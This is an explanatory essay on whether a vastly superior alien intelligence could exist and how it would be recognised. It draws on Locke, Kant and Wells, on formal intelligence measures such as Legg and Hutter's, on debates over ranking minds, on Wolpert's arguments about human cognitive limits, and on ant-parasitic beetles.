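# Vastly Superior Alien Intelligence: Whether It Can Be Ruled Out and How Humans Should Respond

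## The question and the ways a being could be ruled out

A vastly superior alien intelligence is a hypothetical being from beyond the Earth that is far more capable than humans, perhaps as far above us as we are above ants. More exactly, a vastly superior being is a finite agent that outperforms all of humanity, working together, at nearly every task that allows a wide range of performance. Noughts and crosses is not such a task, because a careful child already plays it as well as anyone could. No one has found such a being, but the idea has appeared in philosophy, astronomy and fiction for more than three hundred years.

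Suppose a vastly superior alien intelligence arrives on Earth. Mathematicians ask it whether any odd number is perfect, that is, equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 equals 1 + 2 + 3. They have been unable to answer this question for centuries. Philosophers ask it whether a purely material thing can think. The English philosopher John Locke suspected in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that humans might never know. By evening the alien has answered both questions and given its reasons. The best specialists on Earth study the reasons but can neither follow them nor find a mistake.

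Some people who hear about that afternoon will ask whether a mind so far above the human one could exist at all. Others will grant that it could and ask how anyone would know the visitor had one, since a fraud might have made two lucky guesses and written many pages of impressive gibberish. Governments will have to decide how to treat the visitor, including whether to act on its advice. The answers to these questions are partly independent. A superior being might exist that no human could ever identify, and a person who is certain of the visitor's superiority may still deny that anyone should obey it. But the question of possibility comes first, because the other two arise only if such a being could exist.

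### Four ways to rule something out

A round square is impossible because its description contains a contradiction. If a square has sides two units long, its corners are √2 units (about 1.41) from its centre, and the middle of each side is 1 unit from it. A circle through the corners must have the same centre, because no other point is equally far from all four corners. Since all points on a circle are the same distance from its centre, a round square would need 1 and √2 to be equal. The general rule, which Locke discussed with round and square among his examples, is that the same thing cannot both be and not be. No discovery or intelligence could make such a figure possible. To rule out a superior being in the same way, a critic would have to derive a contradiction from its definition.

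Locke also mentioned a circle equal in area to a square, which he thought humans might never find. That circle exists, and for a square of side *s* its radius is *s*/√π. Ferdinand von Lindemann showed in 1882 that nobody can construct it with compass and straightedge alone, but being unable to construct something by one method doesn't mean it doesn't exist. It is easy to make the same mistake about minds by assuming that a mind humans could never understand could not exist.

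Conceptual confusion is harder to establish. The question "What lies north of the North Pole?" is meaningless, rather than a description of an impossible place, because "north" doesn't apply at the Pole. A critic might claim that "a thought no human could ever understand" is also grammatical but meaningless. Calculation can't settle this, so the critic has to show where the words lose their meaning, and a defender can reply by describing a case to which they would apply.

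The idea of a signal that travels faster than light through empty space has neither fault, since novelists describe such signals and readers understand them. Physical law rules the signal out, and that conclusion is only as reliable as the law, which in this case is very well supported. Physical law also rules out particular abilities for the visitor, such as sending a question to another galaxy and receiving an answer the same day. The visitor could lack that ability and still outperform humanity at nearly everything.

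Often, though, people who call something impossible mean only that they have seen no sign of it. Locke imagined an Englishman raised in Jamaica who had never seen or heard of ice. This man might conclude from experience that water cannot harden, but he would see it freeze if he left a basin of it out on a cold winter night in England.

His experience does count for something, and probability theory gives the amount. Let H be the claim that a superior being exists somewhere within the range of a search, and suppose that the search finds nothing. Then:

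odds of H afterwards = odds of H before × (chance of finding nothing if H is true) ÷ (chance of finding nothing if H is false)

If we ignore false alarms, the last figure is 1. If a search with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the being finds nothing, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were. If the chance was 1 per cent, they fall by only a hundredth. They fall to zero only if the search could not have missed the being. Even then, the searchers would learn only that no such being is there, not that one is impossible. There is presumably no mile-wide sphere of solid gold on Earth, for example, though neither logic nor physics forbids one.

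Ruling something out in principle means excluding it by logic, by the meaning of the concepts or by the laws of physics. Finding no sign of superior beings in the sky can at most make them improbable.

### Superior beings from Locke to Wells

Locke himself thought superior beings likely, though he meant spirits, not inhabitants of planets. He wrote that it is "not impossible to conceive, nor repugnant to reason" that there are many species of spirits, distinguished by properties of which humans have no idea. He argued from the animals, because he saw no gaps in the series below man. Some fish have wings, some birds live in the water, and porpoises have the warm blood and entrails of a hog. He supposed that an infinitely wise and powerful Maker would continue the series upward by equally gentle steps. Since humans are much further from the infinite God than from nothing, he expected more species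 above them than below.

Such beings are conceivable unless someone shows that the idea contains a contradiction, and this claim needs no theology. But the claim that they are probable depends on the Maker. Without him, the smooth series of creatures below humans is not evidence of anything above them, because the highest creature in any such finite series would see the same smooth descent below it.

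Copernican astronomy made the other planets possible homes for superior beings. At the end of the seventeenth century, the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens remarked in *New Conjectures Concerning the Planetary Worlds, Their Inhabitants and Productions* that anyone who takes the Earth for a planet must sometimes think it "not improbable" that the others have inhabitants too. His argument did not require those inhabitants to be more intelligent than people.

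In Epistle I of *An Essay on Man* (1733–34), the poet Alexander Pope ranked all creatures in a "vast chain of being" that runs from God through angels and men to insects. Elsewhere in the poem, superior beings admired a mortal's wisdom in working out the laws of nature and "shew'd a NEWTON as we shew an Ape". Pope compared these beings with the best of humanity, so in his account no human genius can close the gap.

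Immanuel Kant quoted those lines in 1755 and tried to support them with physics. He held that planets further from the sun consist of lighter matter, and that their inhabitants must have finer, more elastic bodies, or the sun's weaker heat could not set them in motion. Since thinking depends on the body, he argued, speed and clarity of thought should improve with distance from the sun. This put the inhabitants of Mercury and Venus at the bottom, humans in the middle, and the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn at the top. He saw further support in Jupiter's ten-hour rotation, because five hours of daylight would be too short for humans, who need time to wake, dress and eat, but ample for quicker creatures. Kant thought the rule close to a demonstrated certainty, but astronomy has since given it no support. His mistake was to draw a conclusion about minds from data only on the densities and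 motions of planets.

H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) also imagines life on Mars, but without the earlier optimism. Its Martians invade the Earth to escape the decline of their older, cooling world. Wells calls their intelligences "greater than man's and yet as mortal as his own". Astronomers in the novel have mapped changing marks on Mars and seen a great light there, but have misread both, so the victims' complacency comes as much from bad interpretation as from missing evidence.

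A finite superior being differs from God in that it can be ignorant, make mistakes, lose a fight and die. In Locke's account, people form the idea of God by taking knowledge, power and other good qualities and removing every limit, while they conceive of lesser spirits as having the same qualities within limits. God remains infinitely above any created being, even one a million times as capable as humanity. Omniscience (knowing everything) and omnipotence (being able to do everything) both lead to well-known paradoxes. A vastly superior being need not have either, so a proof that no mind could know everything would not rule it out.

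### What the word "superior" runs together

Kant expected the most intelligent creatures to be the best behaved, because insight would attract them more strongly than the pleasures of the senses. He even wondered whether the inhabitants of the distant planets were too wise to sin, though he admitted that he had gone beyond what was probable into fantasy. Wells imagined Martians whose struggle to survive on a dying planet had "brightened their intellects, enlarged their powers, and hardened their hearts". Both accounts are coherent, so goodness is not part of the meaning of intelligence. But a philosopher's conjecture and a novel are poor evidence of whether the two tend to go together in fact.

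Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to work things out and find ways of reaching goals; how to measure it is a separate question. Knowledge is what a being has already learned or inherited. Isaac Newton was more intelligent than almost any schoolchild alive today, but he did not know about oxygen or other galaxies, as a schoolchild does. A being can also use technology without the intelligence or knowledge needed to make it. Most drivers could not build an engine, and the visitor may have arrived in a ship that its ancestors designed and that it does not know how to repair. Power, the ability to get what one wants against resistance, is distinct from all three. A visitor locked in a bare room without tools or company may have very little power, while a head of state with a nuclear arsenal has a great deal and may understand no physics.

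Wells's Martians are ahead of humans in some of these and behind in others. Their mathematics is far better than ours, and they change machines as people change clothes. Yet none of the machines has a wheel, and the narrator cannot tell whether the Martians never thought of it, which he finds incredible, or chose to do without it. Mars has no bacteria, either because none ever arose there or because Martian science eliminated them ages ago. After every human weapon has failed against them, the invaders feed on human blood, fall ill and die. Humanity is saved by its inherited resistance to disease, which human cleverness did nothing to produce. It is arguable whether the Martians meet the definition of a vastly superior being, since they defeated the armies that met them but overlooked a danger that any doctor of the 1890s could have named.

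### Superiority of degree and of kind

The visitor's proof about odd perfect numbers might be too long for a person to check. If it had a trillion lines, each simple enough for a student to check, a student checking one line a second without sleep would need nearly 32,000 years. The visitor would then have superiority of degree, meaning that it does what humans can do, but faster, with more memory or with fewer errors. Or the proof might depend on an idea that humans could not grasp with any amount of time, memory or teaching. That would be superiority of kind, though the two could look the same to the specialists in the room.

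Locke describes both a difference of degree and a possible difference of kind. He guessed that higher spirits see at one glance connections among ideas that humans find slowly, often forgetting one before they find the next, which is a difference of degree. The unknown properties that separate his species of spirits suggest a difference of kind, but he recognized that people cannot picture it, because they form every idea of a higher mind by imagining the operations of their own minds to a greater degree.

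Philosophers call a mind's permanent inability to form the concepts needed to understand something *cognitive closure*. If the visitor is superior in kind, it understands something to which humans are cognitively closed. Some doubt that such a gap is possible. *Computational universality* is the ability to carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A laptop with unlimited memory would have it, as would a person with a pencil and unlimited paper. The physicist David Deutsch makes the much bolder claim that humans have *explanatory universality*, the ability to understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, a being can be superior to humans only in degree. Another doubt starts from *translatability*, the possibility of stating in our language what someone says or thinks in another.

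The specialists might be able to test some of the visitor's answers even if they cannot follow its reasons. Computer scientists have devised the *interactive proof*, a question-and-answer procedure that lets a weak checker test the claims of a far stronger party it does not trust. Other terms concern how humans should treat a visitor. *METI*, short for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, means sending signals in the hope that aliens will find them, so it bears on whether to invite a visitor at all. A being has *moral status* if its interests count morally for its own sake. This does not depend on outperforming anyone, and most people think that a dog has it.

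## What it means to be far more capable than humans

Two people who play noughts and crosses without mistakes always draw. An alien visitor, however capable, could not expect to do better than a draw against either of them, because humans can already play the game perfectly.

Chess leaves much more room. Players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two ratings into a forecast. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, then:

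expected score of the stronger player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Two chess players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 points per game. A 400-point rating gap raises the stronger player's expected score to about 0.91, and an 800-point gap raises it to about 0.99, or 99 points from a hundred games. Skill at chess also has a limit, since perfect play exists even though nobody has worked it out. But chess programs beat the world champion by a wide margin, so human players are well short of that limit.

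Chance can also limit performance. *Universal Intelligence* (Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins the coins if right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so always guessing "one" wins half the rounds. If the tosses are truly random, the visitor can't improve on that. It could gain a slight advantage if the coins are biased and nobody has told the players. When each coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best guess is "two", which wins 81 per cent of rounds, and a quick learner will switch to it sooner than a slow one.

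A draw with a child in a game simple enough for the child to play perfectly is no evidence that an alien isn't vastly superior. The definition of a vastly superior being excludes such tasks.

### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the modern idea of superintelligence to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the intellectual activities of any man, however clever, which makes the best individual the standard of comparison. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also considered the higher standard of a system far beyond the combined intellect of humanity.

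Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a human and is vastly smarter.

Speed and numbers can substitute for each other. A student would need nearly 32,000 years to check the trillion-line proof, but one who worked a million times faster would finish in under twelve days, as would a million ordinary students who divided up the lines. But if every step of a task depends on the one before, extra workers have to wait, and only speed helps. Neither speed nor numbers is sure to help with a proof that depends on an idea none of the students would ever have had.

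Superiority in speed or numbers is clearly a difference of degree. Superiority in quality might be a difference of degree or of kind. Bostrom's description of it as "vastly smarter" doesn't settle which, because it doesn't explain what "smarter" means. A measure of intelligence that applied to any agent would provide that explanation.

### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter proposed one. They compared definitions of intelligence by psychologists and took the common core to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

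Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score. An environment, such as chess or the coin game, is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The rewards define the agent's goal. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

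The sign Σ means that V is summed over every computable environment, meaning every environment whose responses, or their probabilities, a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight in a finite total. Each is weighted by 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but there is almost never a short program that prints a given trillion random digits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with K = 2 has a weight of 1/4 and one with K = 5 has a weight of 1/32.

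Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. The doubt is reasonable, since a preference for simple explanations does not show that success in simple environments should count for more.

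Some of the rankings match common sense. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude program that only records which actions have led to reward in the past ranks above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, ranks highest. It weighs every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

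Humans are harder to score. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but did not know how they would do in complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for handling human senses. A person's exact score also can't be calculated, since no program can work out K in every case. Approximations approach the true score only in the limit, so Legg and Veness (2011) warned in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

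The score also has a ceiling below 1, so if humans scored 0.2, nothing could score five times as high, however much more capable it was. This makes a large multiple of the human score an unreliable definition of "vastly superior".

### Changing the reference machine

A toy case with three environments and two agents brings out a deeper difficulty.

| Environment | K | Weight | Reward of agent A | Reward of agent B |
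|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's total is 0.225 + 0.0625 + 0.003125 = 0.290625, and B's is 0.15 + 0.1125 + 0.028125 = 0.290625. B does better in two of the three environments, but A's lead in the heavily weighted first environment exactly offsets B's leads in the other two.

On a different computer, the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the second takes 2. The agents behave as before, but B now leads by 0.328 to 0.241. The two descriptions differ in length by only one bit each from those on the first computer, much as a thought that takes one word in German may take two in English.

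Mathematicians usually ignore such differences because one universal computer can imitate another with a fixed program, so changing machines lengthens any shortest description by at most the length of that program. For a description of a billion bits, a few hundred extra hardly matter. In the intelligence score, however, each extra bit in an environment's shortest description halves that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, though they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

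Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how much the choice of machine can affect an agent's score in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They imagined an environment in which the first action decides everything. If the agent opens with the move that AIXI would make, it receives no reward for ever. If it opens with any other move, it receives the maximum reward for ever. On a machine that describes this environment so briefly that the environment carries 99 per cent of the weight, AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, scores at most 0.01, close to the worst possible, while an agent that opens differently scores at least 0.99. Similarly, for any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

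Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective". Such a machine need not differ much from an ordinary one. Giving the trap 99 per cent of the weight means cutting the weight of everything else to a hundredth, which takes about seven extra bits of description. They regarded the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. The formula therefore gives a definite ranking only after someone has chosen the machine, a choice the mathematics does not determine.

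### Ten years with the technology of 2010

The more recent *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses their score as background and defines superintelligence by comparison with humans. To count as superintelligent, an artificial system would have to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts in virtually every area of human activity. These experts coordinate well, spend ten years on a single problem and use the technology and learning available in 2010. The system should also be at least about ten times as fast.

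Thirty thousand experts would put in 300,000 years of work on each problem, about as much as a research field or a large corporation. The system would have to do better within a year. On tasks where more people don't help, such as chess, humanity may send its best individual instead.

The 2010 cutoff for technology is needed because human ability grows with human tools. Without it, people could in theory match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer, which experts with 2010 technology could not do in ten years. An alien visitor calls for a similar rule. It should be compared with humanity as it was the day before the ship landed, because otherwise humans could equal the visitor at mathematics by asking it for the answers.

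Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, in which a system qualifies if adding a large group of humans would improve its performance by virtually nothing. They set this test aside, partly because it is stricter, perhaps much stricter. For example, a doctor may be far better at medicine than her patients and still treat them better when they tell her where it hurts.

Nobody can assemble the thirty thousand experts and send them back to 2010, so the yardstick is a thought experiment, meant only as an informal guide. For some problems, something like this experiment has already happened. Mathematicians have tried for centuries to determine whether odd perfect numbers exist. An alien that settled the question in an afternoon would meet the standard for that problem, but it would still have to meet it for every other problem.

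### Many abilities and no single scale

A person may accept all of this and still deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus, a squirrel and a parrot. He says he knows of no evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel, he writes, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which few people could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions.

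Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the more careful version of the argument. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting point. But there are very many goals and environments, and no natural way to divide them up or weight them. Any formula for combining the results will have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Leike and Hutter's theorem shows the same problem in one particular formula.

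Their second complaint is that people test intelligence in ways that favor human abilities. Humans cannot sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, most of their plans would fail in the deep sea, and by a dolphin's standards they would seem slow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mind "strange" to the degree that it thinks differently from ours, and they expect a strange intelligence to combine superhuman feats with blunders that few people would make. In their view, an octopus is stranger than a dog, and an AI is stranger still, because an octopus at least shares our need to move about, find food and mate. An alien that evolved on another planet might share those needs too, but there is little reason to expect its strengths and weaknesses to match ours.

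People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every kind of mental performance. But this is evidence about one species, so we cannot infer from it whether an alien that excels at number theory can also cook, negotiate or recognise a face.

Kelly's conclusion still goes further than his argument. He shows that some pairs of minds, such as the squirrel's and the parrot's, can't be ranked by intelligence, but it doesn't follow that no pair can be. Later in the same essay he predicts that artificial minds will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction is clear, and it could turn out to be false. An entity that did do everything we do better would naturally be called "smarter than humans".

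He supports the prediction with an engineer's rule that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. This is plausible when the generalist and the specialists have the same resources. But the visitor only has to beat human specialists, even if specialists of its own kind would beat it. An Olympic decathlete loses to specialists in each event but can still outrun, outjump and outthrow a typical office worker. The visitor could also be a team of specialists acting together, in which case the trade-off within any one of them would matter much less.

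Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that any AI will outperform humans at virtually everything. They think we will probably keep some advantages as long as its architecture differs from ours. This may well be right for unaided minds, but tools weaken the argument. Humans have no electric sense and cannot echolocate usefully across an ocean, yet they build voltmeters and map the sea floor with sonar. An alien visitor with good enough tools could make up for its own weaknesses in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that such broad superiority is unlikely, not that it is impossible in principle.

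### Ahead on nearly every task

The obvious reply to Kelly is that a being that is better than humans on every dimension can be ranked above them without a single scale of intelligence. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, illustrates this with baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit with both accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these skills, and so better overall however the skills are weighted.

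Suppose we add an agent C to the toy case above, and it earns 0.95 in all three environments. C beats A and B on every reference machine because it scores higher than both in each environment, however the environments are weighted.

The definition of a vastly superior being refers to tasks, such as proving theorems or designing bridges, and people can compare results at these without a theory of how minds work. One reader commenting on the post objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence, which would be a serious problem if we had to compare components.

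The definition also says "nearly every" task, so weights come back in, though they do less damage than before. Suppose that performance runs from 0 to 1 and that the visitor leads humanity by at least *d* on most tasks. On the exceptions, let the visitor score 0 and humanity 1, which is as bad as things could be. If *w* is the exceptions' share of the total weight, the visitor still comes out ahead whenever:

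*w* < *d* ÷ (1 + *d*)

With a lead of 0.5, the exceptions can carry almost a third of the weight before the order becomes doubtful, but only about 9 per cent with a lead of 0.1. A being far ahead on most tasks therefore keeps its rank under a wide range of weightings, while one that is slightly ahead may lose it if the list of tasks changes.

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one, so a claim of dominance has to specify a list of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, there is a situation in which they would choose different actions. Some environment leads to exactly that situation, then gives the maximum reward for ever to an agent that makes the first one's choice and nothing to an agent that makes any other. Another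 environment rewards only the second one's choice. Each agent therefore does better than the other in some environment, even if one of them does nothing at all.

So no agent, including the visitor, can be ahead at everything in the widest mathematical sense, and the reply to Kelly works only for a restricted set of tasks. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set too broad could consider only tasks of current and future human interest. That restriction is open to the dolphin's complaint of bias, but here the bias favours humans. If the visitor is better at medicine, engineering, strategy and mathematics, it is better at tasks that humans chose and have practised for thousands of years.

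The word "nearly" is vague, but it still has clear cases, just as people can tell a heap of sand from three grains without knowing exactly where heaps begin. An alien intelligence that outperformed humans in every science but couldn't tell human faces apart would clearly count as superior. Someone could object that recognizing each living person's face is a separate task, so humans would be better at eight billion tasks, but most people would reject that way of counting. An alien intelligence that led humans in half of the sciences and trailed in the other half would be a real borderline case, with no fact to settle whether it was superior.

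## What ants, beetles and apes suggest about human limits

A visitor could outperform humanity at nearly every task while thinking only thoughts that humans could follow if they had enough time. Many writers suspect that a superior mind could also grasp things that no human ever could. Their usual argument starts from other animals:

1. Every other species has limits to what it can understand, and it cannot detect them.
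2. Humans are a species too, and they evolved as the others did.
3. So humans probably have limits that they cannot detect.
4. Another being, with a different brain, may lack those limits.

In a Prospect interview, *Cosmic man* (2010), the British cosmologist Martin Rees said that human brains evolved to cope with life on the African savannah, so there is no particular reason why they should be equipped to understand the deepest levels of reality. Just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory, he said, some aspects of reality could be beyond our brains. In the New Statesman (2010), he guessed that the mathematics of space and time may prove too hard for physicists, but that people will reach their limits first when they try to understand very complex systems, above all their own brains. Rees said only that there "could be" such limits, which is weaker than the "probably" in the list.

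A chimpanzee doesn't know that quantum theory exists, so it isn't puzzled by it. David Wolpert, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point about his dog in an essay for *Aeon*. The dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but Wolpert suspects that it cannot imagine that its food can is made from processed rock, or that the white lines lengthening across the sky come from machines also made from rock. He asks whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist. Presumably it could not. This differs from a student's failure to solve an equation, because the student at least knows that there is an equation to solve. If humans have limits like the dog's, no list of unsolved problems would include the ideas they are missing.

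Unlike his dog, Wolpert can suspect that he has such limits, even though he can't say what lies beyond them.

### Wolpert's case for narrow minds

David Wolpert's *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) sets out a longer version of the case. Weight for weight, only the heart and the liver use more energy than the brain. High abstract intelligence is also very rare among species. Wolpert infers that its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits, or that "evolutionarily speaking, it is stupid to be smart". Natural selection should therefore have left humans with little more intelligence than they needed to find food in African woodland and savannah. If a complete science requires a mental ability that was neither useful there nor a side effect of one that was, we should expect humans to lack it.

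The exception for side effects matters a great deal because abilities that evolved for one purpose can solve problems far removed from it. General relativity was no help to anyone's ancestors, and Einstein still found it. Wolpert sees the difficulty and asks why there is such a gap between avoiding lions and doing what Einstein did. He tentatively suggests a feedback loop in which people invented tools for thinking, these improved their technology and culture, and the improvements led to better tools. But he doubts that the loop has added any wholly new ability to the ones people started with. If he is right, the distance from a hunter-gatherer to Einstein might be tiny compared with what lies beyond both, but he has no way to measure that.

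He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Take all the other species that have ever lived, billions of them, and ask of each whether it could fully understand physical reality. The answer is always no, because human science contains things that no member of those species could grasp. Wolpert then appeals to the rule of succession, a formula of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for predicting the next case from earlier ones. If all *n* cases so far have been alike, then:

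chance that the next case is the same = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

With a billion species, humans would have about one chance in a billion of being able to understand everything.

However, the same rule also gives humans about one chance in a billion of being able to prove that there is no largest prime number, because every other species lacks that ability. Euclid wrote down a proof more than two thousand years ago. The rule fails because it treats humans as just another species picked at random, when they are already an exception in abstract reasoning. Wolpert himself argues that they are, because no other species has transformed the Earth as humans have. He takes this as evidence that none has a science to match theirs, though he considers whether some whales might have the understanding but lack the hands to use it.

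Wolpert's most unusual argument is that everything people understand may fit into strings of symbols only because they cannot conceive of anything that doesn't. Every mathematical statement that people write is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as the five symbols in "1 + 1 = 2". A proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists state their theories in mathematics. Human language has the same form. Some writers have called it lucky that our language can capture the laws of nature. Wolpert imagines an ant that can express the rules of the universe only as scent trails, and wonders whether it would think itself lucky to have just the right ability. He says language developed largely for talk around the campfire, so there is no reason to expect it to suit the deepest structure of reality.

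But finite sentences can describe infinite things. The short phrase "circumference divided by diameter" determines every one of π's endless decimal digits. Mathematicians also use ordinary finite sentences to study infinitely long ones. Wolpert knows this work and replies that finite sentences only let us refer to such things, not hold them in our minds. That is true, but it is also true of a trillion, which nobody can picture and people handle without difficulty.

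Any one language made of finite strings leaves most real numbers without a description of their own. All the finite strings can be put in a single numbered list, and mathematicians have proved that no such list can contain every real number. An alien visitor that also thought in finite strings would have the same limit, so freedom from that limit could not be what made it superior.

Wolpert then asks what else humans might be missing. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot answer questions or even conceive of one. People regard questions as indispensable to understanding anything, and Wolpert wonders whether understanding reality requires another, equally basic mental tool that humans cannot imagine. He distinguishes this from limits that people can describe. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, for example, but everyone can conceive of the number. Nobody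 can give an example of what Wolpert means, because that would require conceiving of it.

He hopes humans might learn whether such things exist by asking someone more intelligent, such as an extraterrestrial civilisation or the successors he expects humans to create. Humans could understand a "yes" even if they could not follow the reasons for it, but they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

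Wolpert points out that his essay consists of English sentences, so if he is right about the limits of strings of symbols, it may miss some fact that would overturn it. He replies that mathematicians trust their theorems even though no sufficiently powerful system of mathematics can prove itself free of contradictions. He argues that the mere possibility of error is no reason to reject an argument. This is fair, but by the same standard, the mere possibility of inconceivable truths is no reason to believe in them.

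### The ant that has met only beetles

Imagine an ant that can compare creatures but has met only other ants, some aphids and one large beetle. The beetle is far stronger than any ant, and its armour resists their bites. The ant concludes that this beetle is the most formidable creature possible, moments before a child steps on it without noticing.

The ant mistakenly treats the greatest thing it has met as the greatest thing possible. Its sample is also biased, because the ant is least able to notice the things that would prove it wrong. A beetle is close enough to the ant's own size to notice, but a person standing over the nest might be too large for the ant to recognise as a creature.

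People make the ant's mistake if they assume that Newton or Einstein came close to the limit of possible intelligence because nobody has met anyone cleverer. An engineer can calculate how high a tower could be from the strength of steel, instead of judging by the tallest one standing. Nobody has a similar calculation that puts the limit of intelligence at the human level, and machines surpassed that level in chess long ago.

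The ant's mistake shows only that never having met a more formidable creature is a poor reason to call one impossible. It doesn't show that there is always a more formidable creature somewhere, because a bad reason can lead to a true conclusion. For example, a man who believed that nothing can outrun light, only because he had never seen anything do so, would be right.

### How some beetles get ants to feed them

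Some real beetles exploit ants without being especially formidable. *Sceptobius lativentris*, a small rove beetle from southern California, lives in the nests of the velvety tree ant. These ants form colonies of about a million workers and are highly aggressive towards other creatures, yet the workers feed the beetle from their mouths. The beetle also eats the ants' eggs and larvae.

*Symbiotic entrenchment through ecological Catch-22* (Naragon, Viliunas and colleagues, 2026) explains how the beetle does this. Ants recognise their nestmates by a blend of waxy compounds on the body, called cuticular hydrocarbons, which differs from colony to colony. A young beetle makes its own blend, which would give it away inside the nest. After the beetle emerges as an adult, the genes that produce these compounds shut down, leaving it without a blend of its own. It climbs onto a worker, grips the ant's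 antennae in its jaws, and scrapes its feet over the ant's body and then over its own.

To check that this transfers the scent, the researchers put hydrocarbons labelled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, on some ants. A day later they found the labelled compounds on the beetles living with them. The beetles match the scent so closely that a beetle's hydrocarbon blend is no further from the colony's average than a typical ant's is. When some of the beetles then groomed a different beetle species, whose blend only roughly resembles the ants', they picked up that species' scent, and the ants repeatedly attacked them.

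The European rove beetle *Lomechusoides strumosus* uses touch as well as scent to get into ant nests. *Behavior and exocrine glands in the myrmecophilous beetle Lomechusoides strumosus* (Hölldobler, Kwapich and Haight, 2018) describes the process. When an ant approaches, the beetle holds out its legs, which the ant licks, and bends round to touch the ant with its antennae. It also presents the tip of its abdomen, which secretes substances that calm the ant. After five to twenty minutes, it lets the ant reach the tufts of golden hair along its sides, where glands release a substance that probably imitates the scent of ant larvae. The ant seizes a tuft, the beetle folds its legs like a pupa, and the ant carries it inside to the chamber where the colony keeps its young.

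Once there, the beetle reaches for a worker's mouthparts, and the worker usually brings up food. The researchers gave ants honey water containing radioactive phosphorus and measured where the phosphorus went. After a day, beetles that had been living with those ants contained about as much of it as the ants did. Hölldobler and colleagues concluded that such beetles "have broken the ants' communication code".

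*Enforced specificity of an entrenched symbiosis* (Wagner, Wong and colleagues, 2025) shows how little the beetle *Sceptobius* needs to understand to break an ant colony's chemical code. The beetles groomed dead ants, and other beetles that carried the ants' scent, but ignored dead ants that the researchers had washed clean with a solvent. When the researchers painted a ring of ant chemicals on a glass floor, beetles often followed it for tens or even hundreds of metres. Nothing in these results suggests that the beetle has worked out how a colony recognises its members. Its method evolved by natural selection, over at most about 31 million years since its lineage separated from free-living relatives.

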